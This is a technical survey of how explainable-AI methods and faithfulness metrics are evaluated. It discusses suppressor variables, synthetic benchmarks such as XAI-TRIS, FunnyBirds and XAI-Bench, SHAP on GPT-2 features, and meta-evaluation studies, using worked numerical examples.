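The *pattern method* scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. It is the only method in the table that gives feature 2 a score of zero.

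Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard any credit for feature 2 as a false positive. They require a *statistical association property*, meaning that an explainer may give a feature importance only if that feature is associated with the label. They argue that people may otherwise draw the wrong conclusions from explanations. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and a model uses age to correct for the normal rise in blood pressure over a lifetime. A doctor who sees "age" highlighted may conclude that age predicts the disease, or that the model is wrong. An auditor may think a model discriminates by a protected attribute when it only uses that attribute to remove related variation from other features.

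*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem. With s = 1 and d = −2, the input is (−1, −2), and Integrated Gradients returns (−1, 2), which now ranks the suppressor first.

The opposing view is that an explanation of a model must report what the model does. Changing the second input from 2 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3, but an explanation that gives feature 2 no importance implies no change. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, follow Chen and colleagues in recommending interventional scores for explaining a model and observational scores for learning about the data. But both versions of SHAP assign importance to the suppressor here, so choosing between them doesn't settle the dispute.

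No explainer can satisfy both the statistical association property and one of the axioms behind Integrated Gradients. Under that axiom, if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get some importance. For the input (3, 2) and the baseline (3, 0), the axiom requires that feature 2 get some importance, but the property forbids it.

Much of the disagreement is about what "changing feature 2" means. If the noise rises by 1, both sensors record the rise and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues mean this kind of change when they describe a similar model as invariant to its suppressor. But if the second sensor breaks and returns zero, the noise stays in the output. An engineer needs the faithful explanation, (3, −2), because relying on (1, 0) might lead them to disconnect a sensor that the model needs. A scientist needs (1, 0), because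 relying on (3, −2) might lead them to study a variable that is unrelated to the label.

The pattern method's score of zero for feature 2 also depends on the model having removed the noise. For g(x) = x₁, the covariances are (2, 1), so the method gives feature 2 credit even though g ignores it. It gives feature 2 no credit in the model that needs it to remove the noise.

### Tetromino shapes in noise

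Clark and colleagues built XAI-TRIS on the view that crediting a suppressor is an error. Its images contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. A classifier has to separate two classes in one of four scenarios:

- *Linear:* a T near the top left marks one class, and an L near the bottom right marks the other.
- *Multiplicative:* the same shapes multiply the background instead of being added to it.
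- *Moving shapes:* the T or L appears at a random position and rotation.
- *XOR:* both shapes always appear, each with a positive or negative sign, and the class depends on whether the signs match.

Each scenario has three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. That makes 12 datasets, each with 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels. The smoothed noise creates suppressors, because pixels outside a shape then carry information about the noise inside it.

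Clark and colleagues trained linear models, fully connected networks and convolutional networks, and required at least 80% test accuracy. They compared 16 explainers with four baselines that ignore the model: two edge detectors, random scores and the image itself. Three metrics compare a heat map with the planted pixels:

precision = share of the k highest-scoring pixels that are planted, where k is the number of planted pixels

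EMD score = 1 − (cost of moving the heat map onto the planted pixels) / (longest distance between two pixels)

importance mass accuracy = importance on planted pixels / total importance

The EMD score uses the earth mover's distance within one image. Higher is better on all three.

No explainer scored best in every test. Most scored lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise. With smoothed noise, a simple edge detector scored higher than nearly all of them on moving shapes and XOR, although it does not use the model.

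The design made the edge detector's task somewhat easier. To make the moving shapes learnable, Clark and colleagues gave them a weight of 0.375 to 0.6 in the image, compared with 0.02 to 0.1 in the linear scenario, so their outlines were easy to see. Smooth backgrounds also contain few sharp edges.

The lower scores with smoothed noise may reflect worse explanations or a flaw in the benchmark. The linear model reached 89.7% accuracy with independent noise and a shape weight of 0.03, but 100% with smoothed noise and a weight of 0.02. The fainter shape was easier to classify, probably because the model could estimate smooth noise from nearby pixels and subtract it. If so, an explainer that highlights those pixels describes the model correctly but gets a lower score on the benchmark.

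The XOR scenario also shows a problem with the statistical association property. The T and the L are each positive in half of the images of each class, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Under a literal reading of the property, the planted shapes should therefore get no credit. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features that are tied to the label "by construction".

A looser rule could credit any feature that improves the prediction when added to some others. It would credit the two shapes, but also the suppressor in the sensor example, because adding feature 2 to feature 1 cuts the error from 0.5 to 0. To treat the two cases differently, the evaluator has to know how the data arose. This is known for XAI-TRIS but often not for an ordinary dataset.

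### A shared platform for these tests

In *EXACT*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe a prototype web platform where researchers submit an explainer's code. The platform runs the code on XAI-TRIS-style challenges with hidden answers, computes the same three metrics and places the explainer on a leaderboard.

When the paper was written, they had tested the prototype only on XAI-TRIS and planned to add two more datasets. One overlays three to five artificial lesions on brain scans from 1,007 healthy adults, and the classifier has to tell round lesions from irregular ones. The other uses images of 8 × 8 pixels in which a signal and a distractor each consist of two blobs. The two patterns overlap at the top left, so the distractor's other blob, at the top right, is a suppressor whose position the evaluator knows exactly. In XAI-TRIS, the suppressors are spread across the background,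 so the evaluator doesn't know their exact positions.

### Reducing false positives

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the pattern method to models that aren't linear. Their explainer, PatternLocal, works in three steps:

1. Fit a linear model around the input, as LIME does.
2. Apply this linear model to real training inputs, giving more weight to those near the input.
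3. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with the linear model's output, divided by the variance of that output.

In the XAI-TRIS tests with a fully connected network, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explainers on XOR and moving shapes, except that the edge detectors did as well as or better than PatternLocal on moving shapes with smoothed noise. The edge detectors failed on example brain scans with artificial lesions, which have no clear edges.

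Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each explainer's settings, separately for each dataset and classifier, to bring its heat maps as close as possible to the planted pixels on validation images. They then tested on new images. The results therefore show what each explainer can achieve when the correct explanations are available for tuning, which they are not for users with real data.

The method also has to trade off locality against removing suppressors. In the sensor example, suppose a training input's weight falls with its distance from the explained input, following a normal curve with standard deviation h.

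| Width of the neighbourhood, h | PatternLocal scores for features 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| unlimited | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0.91, −0.09) |
| 1 | (0.67, −0.33) |
| close to 0 | (0.5, −0.5) |

In a narrow neighbourhood, the two sensors' readings are almost uncorrelated, so their covariance can no longer be used to identify feature 2 as noise. Gjølbye and colleagues derive a score of exactly zero for the suppressor in a three-feature XOR example. They derive it for any neighbourhood that treats all directions alike, but it holds only when the neighbourhood is very wide, because the derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset and weighting the nearby points changes them.

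### When the model ignores what the evaluator planted

A model could use a planted feature, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. In the linear XAI-TRIS scenario, the absence of a T at the top left is as informative as the presence of an L at the bottom right. So a model could classify images by looking only at the top-left corner, even though the answer key contains both shapes.

To see the effect on the metrics, suppose the evaluator plants information in pixels 1 and 4 of a four-pixel row, but the model uses only pixel 1.

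| Heat map | What it highlights | EMD score | Importance mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) | both planted pixels | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | the pixel the model uses | 0.50 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | the planted pixel it ignores | 0.50 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | a background pixel | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | everything equally | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The correct explanation of this model gets the same EMD score as a heat map that highlights only background, and a worse score than one that highlights everything. It gets a perfect score on importance mass accuracy, but so does a heat map that highlights only the planted pixel that the model ignores. Clark and colleagues added importance mass accuracy because, as they acknowledge, a model may use only some of the planted pixels. The metric doesn't penalize a faithful explainer for leaving out planted pixels that the model ignores,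 but it can't detect an unfaithful explainer that highlights only planted pixels.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) argue in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that a graph-classifying neural network may reach its answer without using the planted evidence. An explainer that describes such a network correctly will then score badly when its output is compared with that evidence. The Jagged Boundary dataset has the same weakness, because its correct explanations describe the data rather than the model trained on it.

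Evaluators can check for this in three ways, and the checks work best together.

*Accuracy* can show that a model used the planted features if the task can't be solved without them. In the XOR scenario, a classifier that uses only one shape gets 50% accuracy, so the networks' accuracy of 99.9% to 100% shows that they used at least part of both. In the linear scenario, one shape is enough, so even perfect accuracy wouldn't show which one the model used.

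*Interventions* test the features directly. The evaluator erases the T, then the L, and records how the output changes. If erasing the L has no effect, alone or together with other changes, the L doesn't belong in that model's key. Erasing a shape again gives the model an unfamiliar input, unless the training data included images with missing shapes.

*Testing several trained models* shows whether a result comes from the explainer or from one network. Clark and colleagues trained five models per setting but scored all the explanations against the same ground truth. Suppose interventions show that three of the five models use only the T and two use both shapes. A faithful explainer should then give different heat maps for the two groups, so each group needs its own ground truth.

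### Exact answers from a known distribution

Liu and colleagues' library, XAI-Bench, uses synthetic data in a different way. It explains the trained model, whatever features that model uses. The synthetic data provides the exact distribution of each feature given the others, which real data does not.

Observational Shapley values depend on the distribution of the features. XAI-Bench generates its data from a known distribution, so it can calculate these values exactly and correlate an explainer's scores with them. The calculation covers every subset of features, so the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of features.

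Liu and colleagues tested this on generated data with correlations of 0.5 and on imitations of two real datasets, one about wine quality and the other about forest fires.

| Explainer | Generated data, neural network | Imitated wine data, decision tree | Imitated fire data, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR, which allows for correlated features | 0.93 | 0.95 | not tested |
| SHAP | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
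| LIME | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| MAPLE | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| breakDown, which removes features greedily | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.11 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

SHAPR's lead is unsurprising, because it was designed to approximate these Shapley values. The test treats the exact Shapley values as the correct explanation, so it measures how well other methods approximate them but can't show that they are the right explanation. On the imitated wine data, SHAPR matched the exact Shapley values best, but it scored only 0.55 on a version of ROAR, below the 0.70 of random scores.

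XAI-Bench also lets the evaluator vary the correlation between features while holding everything else fixed. Most explainers became less faithful as the correlation rose, and LIME's faithfulness score fell by as much as 90% when features were almost perfectly correlated. Part of this fall comes from the metric. Suppose f(x) = x₁ + x₂, the correlation is 0.99 and the input is (1, 0.98). Replacing feature 1 with its expected value of 0.97 changes the output by 0.03, and replacing feature 2 with its expected value of 0.99 changes it by 0.01. The metric then ranks features by their small departures from their expected values, which have little to do with how much each feature contributes to the output.

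In a conference paper, Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) re-evaluated five explainers and reached similar conclusions. Correlation affected explanation quality more than the choice of explainer did. MAPLE beat the Shapley-based methods when correlation was high, and adding features degraded LIME's explanations the most. They found exact methods infeasible beyond ten features and recommend repeating runs with different random seeds. Their abstract reports no scores, so the size of these effects is unclear.

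Researchers still use the library to support new methods. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) uses three of the library's data types to compare a network that produces its own explanations with LIME, SHAP and random scores. A good result in this comparison depends on the library's definition of a correct explanation.

### Birds with removable parts

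Removing part of a photograph usually leaves an image unlike those the network was trained on. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this problem by using 50,500 computer-drawn birds. Every bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and each of the 50 species is a unique combination of these parts. The drawing program can redraw any bird without its beak, and the training set includes birds with missing parts. For an incomplete bird, the network learns to give equal probability to every species that matches the remaining parts.

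The evaluator removes each part in turn and records how far the score of the correct species falls. An explainer's heat map becomes comparable with these numbers when the evaluator adds up the importance within each part. The *single deletion* score is

SD = 1/2 + ρ/2

where ρ is the average rank correlation between the explainer's part scores and the measured falls. Random scores get 0.5 on average. If an explainer ranks the five parts correctly except for swapping the first two, ρ is 0.9 and SD is 0.95.

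This key describes the trained model, but it assumes that the parts act separately. Suppose a network can recognise a species from either its tail or its wings. Removing one changes the output little because the other remains, so both look unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that real models needn't process parts individually and call their key an approximation.

A second test in the benchmark uses the design of the species to list every set of parts that is enough to identify the bird, and gives full marks to an explanation that contains any one of these sets. An explainer can pass by naming the beak and tail even if the network relied on the wings and feet. Hesse and colleagues therefore combine it with tests that keep or remove the parts an explanation names and check whether the prediction changes. They also penalise explanations that name parts with no effect.

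The test covered 24 combinations of network and explainer. Integrated Gradients did best on average among the explainers that work with any network. All the methods were weak on single deletion. They tended to find the important areas but failed to put them in the right order. The ranking of the explainers also changed from one network to another. For example, whether RISE did better than the gradient multiplied by the input depended on the network.

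### Steering features inside a language model

Interventions can also establish the correct explanation for features that a model develops internally. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied one with 32,768 features to GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

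They first trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from these features whether a film review is positive, and ran SHAP on the probe. They obtained the answer key by *steering*, which meant raising one feature's activation, letting the language model continue its computation, and measuring the change in the relative probability of "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. They did this for 116 features that were active in at least 5% of reviews and had some weight in the linear probe.

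The table shows rank correlations with the measured effects. "Importance" compares the sizes of the scores and ignores their signs, while "direction" keeps the signs.

| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | the probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |

Both of SHAP's importance correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but neither of its direction correlations did. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that an explainer can be informative about importance but not about direction.

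For the linear probe, the method of averaging largely explains the missing direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP scores over 2,000 reviews. With a linear probe, this average equals

weight × (mean activation in the 2,000 reviews − mean activation in the background sample)

Both samples are random draws from the same dataset, so the difference between their mean activations would be zero with unlimited data. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and a mean activation of 0.50 in the reviews and 0.53 in the background. Its average score is −0.06, although the feature always pushes the probe towards "positive". Another background sample with a mean of 0.47 would give +0.06. The sign depends on which samples are drawn, so one should expect a correlation near zero.

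SHAP scores for single reviews don't have this problem, because an active feature is usually above its background mean, which gives its score the same sign as its weight. Among active features, these local scores had a direction correlation of 0.144, compared with −0.311 for the averages. A fairer global test would have averaged the absolute scores and reported the sign of the weight separately.

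The key also describes a different system from the one SHAP explained, because steering measures effects on the language model, while SHAP's scores explain the linear probe. The probe is right on 76% of reviews, but it may rely on features that accompany positive reviews without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful". If so, a low correlation would show that the probe is a poor guide to the language model, even though SHAP's scores are exact for the probe.

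Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. After they added a clause that expressed sentiment, SHAP gave a changed feature a higher score than another feature chosen at random 79% of the time. After they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The language model's preference moved in the expected direction for only 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions, so this answer key contains errors too.

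In their results, agreement between explanation methods was not a reliable substitute for knowing the correct explanation. On the neural probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but none had a correlation above 0.28 with the measured effects.

### From synthetic data to real models

Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between realistic data and known answers, and expect a gap between synthetic and real datasets. The benchmarks give some evidence of how large that gap is. The edge detectors that beat most explainers on tetrominoes failed on brain scans, so their success depended on sharp outlines. On FunnyBirds, the ranking of explainers changed when only the network changed, so it is unlikely to hold for hospital scans.

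Hesse and colleagues are more optimistic. They tried photographic backgrounds and textured parts, and their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. They also say their findings appear to carry over to real data, mainly because several match earlier work. However, they found that taking absolute values of Integrated Gradients slightly lowered its overall score, contrary to earlier results from tests on single pixels.

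*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that the effect of suppressors on real explanations is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. It recommends simulating data that resemble the user's own.

Liu and colleagues built one such simulation by imitating the wine data. They measured the correlations between its 11 features, generated normally distributed features with the same correlations, and labelled each new wine according to the most similar real ones. They measured how far each imitated feature's distribution was from the real one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The average was 0.20, which they call a good fit. This check compares one feature at a time, so it can't show whether the imitation preserves relationships more complicated than a correlation.

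A lender could stay closer to its own data by keeping the real applicants and replacing only the label. For example, it could generate defaults from a formula that uses income and missed payments but not postcode, which is correlated with income. The lender then trains its usual kind of model on these labels, changes each input to see which ones the model uses, and runs the explainers. If the model ignores postcode but an explainer ranks it highly, the lender knows that, on data with the same correlations as its own, this explainer can mistake a correlated feature for one the model uses. Repeating the test with several formulas and several trained models would show how often that happens.

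## Testing the faithfulness metrics themselves

Researchers can use models with known workings to test both explainers and faithfulness metrics. A metric should give consistent results (*reliability*) and measure only faithfulness (*validity*). Testing a metric for either property is called *meta-evaluation*.

A metric can be reliable and still be wrong. Suppose an evaluator scores each explanation by the share of importance it gives to the larger feature. At the input (4, 1), max(x₁, x₂) returns feature 1, so its gradient is (1, 0) and gets the highest possible score of 1. At the same input, min(x₁, x₂) returns feature 2, so its gradient is (0, 1) and gets 0. These scores are repeatable and don't change when the input changes slightly, but the metric uses only the input and the explanation, so it can't test whether the explanation matches the model.

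Evaluators usually test reliability first because they can do so without knowing the correct explanation. A metric whose scores are mostly noise can't be valid either, so evaluators can reject a metric that fails this test without testing its validity.

### Do different images rank the explainers alike?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used tests from psychology, where researchers use them to check questionnaires and the people who score them. They trained one image classifier on CIFAR10 and explained its predictions for 10,000 test images with heat maps from four explainers and an edge detector. They then scored the heat maps with faithfulness estimate and two versions of AOPC (the average fall in output), one removing the most relevant pixels first and the other the least relevant. They computed each metric twice, once replacing the removed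 pixels with the average colour and once with random colours.

| Test | Question | Range of results |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater reliability | Do different images rank the explainers in the same order? | α from 0.04 to 0.48 |
| Inter-method reliability | Do images with high scores for one explainer have high scores for the others? | average correlation from 0.13 to 0.67 |
| Internal consistency | Do different metrics agree about the same explainer's heat maps? | correlation from −0.22 to 0.77 |

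Krippendorff's α is 1 if a metric ranks the explainers in the same order on every image and about 0 if the orders are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and no metric reached 0.65. The highest value, 0.48, fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank was more consistent across images than those of the real explainers.

An α of 0.65 is a stricter threshold than it may look. With two explainers and many images, α equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which the first explainer wins. Reaching 0.65 therefore requires one explainer to win on about 90% of the images. If it wins on 80%, α is only 0.36, even though it would almost always have the most wins over thousands of images. A low α is a serious problem for judging the explanation of a single image, but less of one for choosing an explainer by its average score. A low α may also be accurate,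 because different explainers may really be better on different images.

High inter-method reliability is not clearly a good sign. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses these tests, treats it as desirable for an image that scores high with one explainer to score high with all of them. But a metric that measured only how easily each image's prediction changes, regardless of the explanation, would pass this test perfectly.

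The same effect may explain the highest correlation between different metrics, which was 0.77 for SHAP between the two removal orders. A large fall in the classifier's confidence is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first and bad when the least relevant are removed first. So unless Tomsett and colleagues reversed a sign without mentioning it, SHAP tended to do well by one metric on the images where it did badly by the other. This is probably because the classifier loses confidence easily on some images, whichever pixels are removed.

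The edge detector results show that a metric can be stable in one respect and still be wrong. Changing the replacement colour changed the ranking of the explainers when the most relevant pixels were replaced first, but not when the least relevant were replaced first. The second metric is more reliable by this check, but it gave the edge detector the best score. It did so because an edge detector assigns low importance to large areas of one colour, and painting over those areas removes little that the classifier needs.

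Sarpong and Commey cite this work as showing that the best method by one metric is often the worst by another, and advise evaluators to use several metrics and report where they disagree. The advice is sensible, but "often" overstates the evidence. The gradient multiplied by the input ranked first under one removal order and last under the other when the average colour was the replacement. That result comes from one classifier on one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues describe their results as an illustration that such metrics can be unreliable.

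### Stable under noise, responsive to disruption

Consistency alone is a weak requirement, since a metric that always returned the same number would be perfectly consistent. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, therefore add a second one. Their software, MetaQuantus, checks that a metric's scores stay stable under minor noise and change when something disrupts the prediction. The procedure has four steps:

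1. Choose whether to disturb the input, by adding random noise to it, or the model, by multiplying its weights by random numbers centred on 1.
2. Add noise weak enough to leave the predicted class unchanged, explain the prediction again, and recompute the metric. Repeat this several times.
3. Do the same with noise strong enough to change the predicted class. The new explanations still concern the original class.
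4. Average four results into a *meta-consistency* score:

MC = (a + b + c + d)/4

Here a is the average p-value from a Wilcoxon test that compares the metric's scores before and after minor noise, and b is 1 minus the same average for disruptive noise. c is the share of explainers' ranks that minor noise leaves unchanged, and d is the share of scores that get worse under disruptive noise. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

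Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics, two of them faithfulness metrics, on four image datasets. The table shows their ImageNet results, averaged over disturbed inputs and disturbed models. The last two rows give calculated values for two useless metrics.

| Metric | a | b | c | d | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping (a form of deletion) | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
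| Pointing Game (is the top-scoring pixel inside a marked region?) | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Random numbers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same number every time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Pixel-flipping had the highest score of the ten metrics. Faithfulness correlation scored close to what random numbers would on all four parts. With three explainers, random scores would leave a third of the ranks unchanged, and faithfulness correlation left 34% unchanged.

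The Pointing Game is stable but barely responds to disruption. Hedström and colleagues suggest that the marked regions are too large. If an object fills most of the picture, the top-scoring pixel will probably fall inside it even when the explanation is meaningless.

The meta-consistency score has its own flaws. A p-value averages 0.5 when there is no real difference, so a metric whose scores vary slightly at random, with no overall shift, gets about 0.5 for a. Even with perfect results on everything else, its total is only 0.88. The p-values also depend on the number of images, because a larger sample makes a tiny shift significant.

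A more serious problem is that MetaQuantus assumes disruption should make explanations worse. Suppose the noise changes the weights of a linear model, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, to −1 and 3. The input gradient changes from (2, 1) to (−1, 3), and in both cases it predicts every change in output exactly. A valid metric such as infidelity is therefore 0 before and after the disruption. MetaQuantus would give that metric 0 for both b and d, because its scores neither change nor get worse.

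Some of the change in pixel-flipping scores under noise may also have little to do with the explanations. The metric tracks the probability of the original class. Once the noise has made the model prefer another class, that probability is usually lower before any pixels are flipped, whatever their order.

Hedström and colleagues warn that reliability does not imply validity, and this also applies to attempts to improve reliability. Eiras-Franco and colleagues report that subtracting the score of the inverted explanation makes existing metrics statistically more reliable. But the same subtraction, applied to the larger-feature metric at the start, would give the correct explanation of min(x₁, x₂) a score of −1 every time.

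### Telling an explainer from random scores

The next test asks whether a metric can tell better explanations from worse ones. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define a metric's *diagnosticity* as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

D(F) = P(F prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

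To estimate it, they needed pairs in which one explanation was known to be better. They took one explanation of each text from LIME, word omission, input gradients or Integrated Gradients, and made the other by giving every word a random score. They generated 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, the language model BERT and a convolutional network.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Average model runs per explanation |
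|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (correlates scores with outputs as words return) | 73% | 75% | 87 |
| Correlation of scores with outputs as words disappear | 67% | 71% | 87 |
| Share of words to remove before the prediction changes | 68% | 64% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the prediction | 8% | 10% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did well and need few model runs. The last metric has only two possible values, depending on whether removing the top word changes the prediction, so most pairs tie. Ties count as failures, which makes the metric look much worse than guessing. Suppose removing the top word changes the prediction for 10% of the real explanations and 2% of the random ones, independently. The metric then scores the real explanation higher in 9.8% of pairs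 and the random one higher in 1.8%, and the other 88.4% tie. So the metric is usually uninformative, but when there is no tie, it is right far more often than wrong.

The percentages also depend on how often the real explanation is better than the random one. Chan and colleagues prove that the error in their estimate is small if exceptions are rare, but they have no way to count them. If the random explanation were better in one pair out of five, a metric that was right 93% of the time would have a measured diagnosticity of only 76%. The figure for comprehensiveness could therefore reflect a mediocre metric, or a good one tested on too many pairs in which the random explanation was better.

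Diagnosticity can vary widely between studies. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports an average of 0.394 for a normalized version of comprehensiveness, compared with about 0.76 for the ordinary version in Chan and colleagues' tests. The paper's proposed replacement, Soft-NC, reached 0.529. Soft-NC and the related Soft-NS did better than the older metrics in 16 of 18 cases. Huang and Chan later found that both depend on the size of an explainer's scores, which these comparisons had not revealed.

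Most comparisons require a metric to tell two explainers apart, which is harder than telling an explainer from random scores. For one film review, Chan and colleagues found that LIME was the best of four explainers by the share of words needed to change the prediction and the worst by sufficiency. Both metrics had done well at distinguishing explainers from random scores, with diagnosticities well above 50%.

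### Decision trees as an answer key

A model with readable workings avoids the assumption that explainers are better than random. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees, which reach each prediction through a series of yes/no tests on single features. They worked in four steps:

1. They took two public datasets, each with 52,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. The images have 128 × 128 pixels, and the label is a number calculated from how many of each shape an image contains. The backgrounds are black in one dataset and textured in the other.
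2. They trained a decision tree on 50,000 images from each dataset, treating every pixel as a feature.
3. For each of the remaining 2,000 images, they followed the tree's path to its prediction. They marked the pixels tested on that path as important and weighted them by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training labels are at each test.
4. They treated these explanations as perfect and scored them with four metrics.

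| Metric | Value they expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region perturbation (average fall in output) | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current faithfulness metrics are not reliable enough for real use. According to their abstract, the best metric was 30% away from the expected value, but neither experiment gives that figure. The best average was 21% below the expected value of 1 with black backgrounds and 51% below it with textured ones.

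That conclusion requires the explanations to be perfect in the sense that each metric tests, and they needn't be. Take a tree that uses three of an image's 16,384 pixels:

- If pixel 1 is black, the output is 0.
- If pixels 1 and 2 are both white, the output is 0.2.
- If pixel 1 is white and pixel 2 is black, the output is 1 when pixel 3 is white and 0.4 when it is black.

Suppose pixels 1 and 3 are white and pixel 2 is black, so the output is 1. The tree has tested all three pixels. Turning only pixel 1, 2 or 3 black lowers the output by 1, 0 or 0.6, respectively. Pixel 2 has no effect because it is already black, although the tree would have taken a different path if it had been white.

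The table shows the faithfulness estimate for five explanations of this prediction, assuming that all eight patterns of the three pixels are equally common in the training data. The unused pixels get a score of zero and have no effect on the output.

| What "importance" means | Scores for pixels 1, 2 and 3 | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The pixel is on the path | (1, 1, 1) | 0.79 |
| Variance of the labels at each test | (0.104, 0.108, 0.090) | 0.78 |
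| Change in the average output after each test | (0.225, 0.25, 0.3) | 0.77 |
| Shapley value, starting from a black image | (0.7, 0, 0.3) | 0.99 |
| Fall in output when the pixel turns black | (1, 0, 0.6) | 1 |

All five explanations describe the tree correctly, and the metric works correctly in every row. The second row uses a definition close to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' and scores 0.78. Their average of 0.775 comes from much larger trees, so the similarity is a coincidence, but the example shows that a difference in definitions alone can produce a shortfall of that size.

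The other expected values have similar problems. Infidelity requires scores measured in output per unit of feature, but impurity scores have different units. If white pixels have the value 255, a score of 0.104 implies that turning pixel 1 black lowers the output by about 27. The output actually falls by 1, so the squared gap is about 656. The maximum for region perturbation isn't always 1. A tree's predictions are averages of labels, so they can't go below −0.92, the lower limit for labels in these datasets. If the prediction for an image is −0.5, no explanation can produce an average fall of more than 0.42.

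The scores of both correlation metrics fell sharply on textured backgrounds. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar inputs, since black patches are more unusual there. But on a black background, turning a pixel black changes the image only if the pixel belongs to a shape, while on a textured background it almost always does. The two trees also differ, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

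An additive model is a fairer first test. For f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 3), removing the features separately lowers the output by 2 and 3, and removing both lowers it by 5. The contributions (2, 3) should therefore get a perfect score on faithfulness correlation, and the gradient (2, 1) should get a perfect infidelity of 0. A worse result would mean there is an error in the software or its settings. But metrics disagree mainly when features interact, so passing this test shows little about how a metric behaves on a neural network.

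### Judging explainers by metrics and metrics by explainers

Without such a model, meta-evaluation easily becomes circular. Evaluators use comprehensiveness to identify good explainers, but Chan and colleagues tested it using explainers they already assumed were good. They acknowledge this paradox, but argue that explainers are very likely to be more faithful than random scores because explainers draw on the model's behaviour and random scores do not.

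The defence is reasonable for most explainers, but it doesn't remove a second source of circularity. Word omission is occlusion applied to words, so it tests importance in much the same way as comprehensiveness. Word omission is therefore likely to beat random scores on comprehensiveness even if removing words is a poor way to find out what the model relies on. The opposite difficulty arises with ROAR, where some popular explainers did no better than random rankings. That result could have been evidence against the explainers or against ROAR.

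Changing a model in a known way partly avoids the circularity of testing faithfulness metrics. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does this for explanations that language models write in words. It edits a model's knowledge in two different ways that lead to the same answer. For example, both edited models should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, one because it treats Berlin as the capital and the other because it treats London as the capital. The explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful to the first model but not to the second, so a good metric should score it higher for the first model.

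Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on two models (7 and 9 billion parameters) and four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and reasoning in several steps. Some metrics damage the model's written reasoning, for example by cutting it short or adding mistakes, and check whether the answer changes. Another uses SHAP to compare the words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. All seven often failed to beat a random baseline.

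Metrics with continuous scores did better than those that only return "faithful" or "unfaithful". Ties probably explain part of this, because the formula again counts a pair as a success only if the faithful explanation scores strictly higher.

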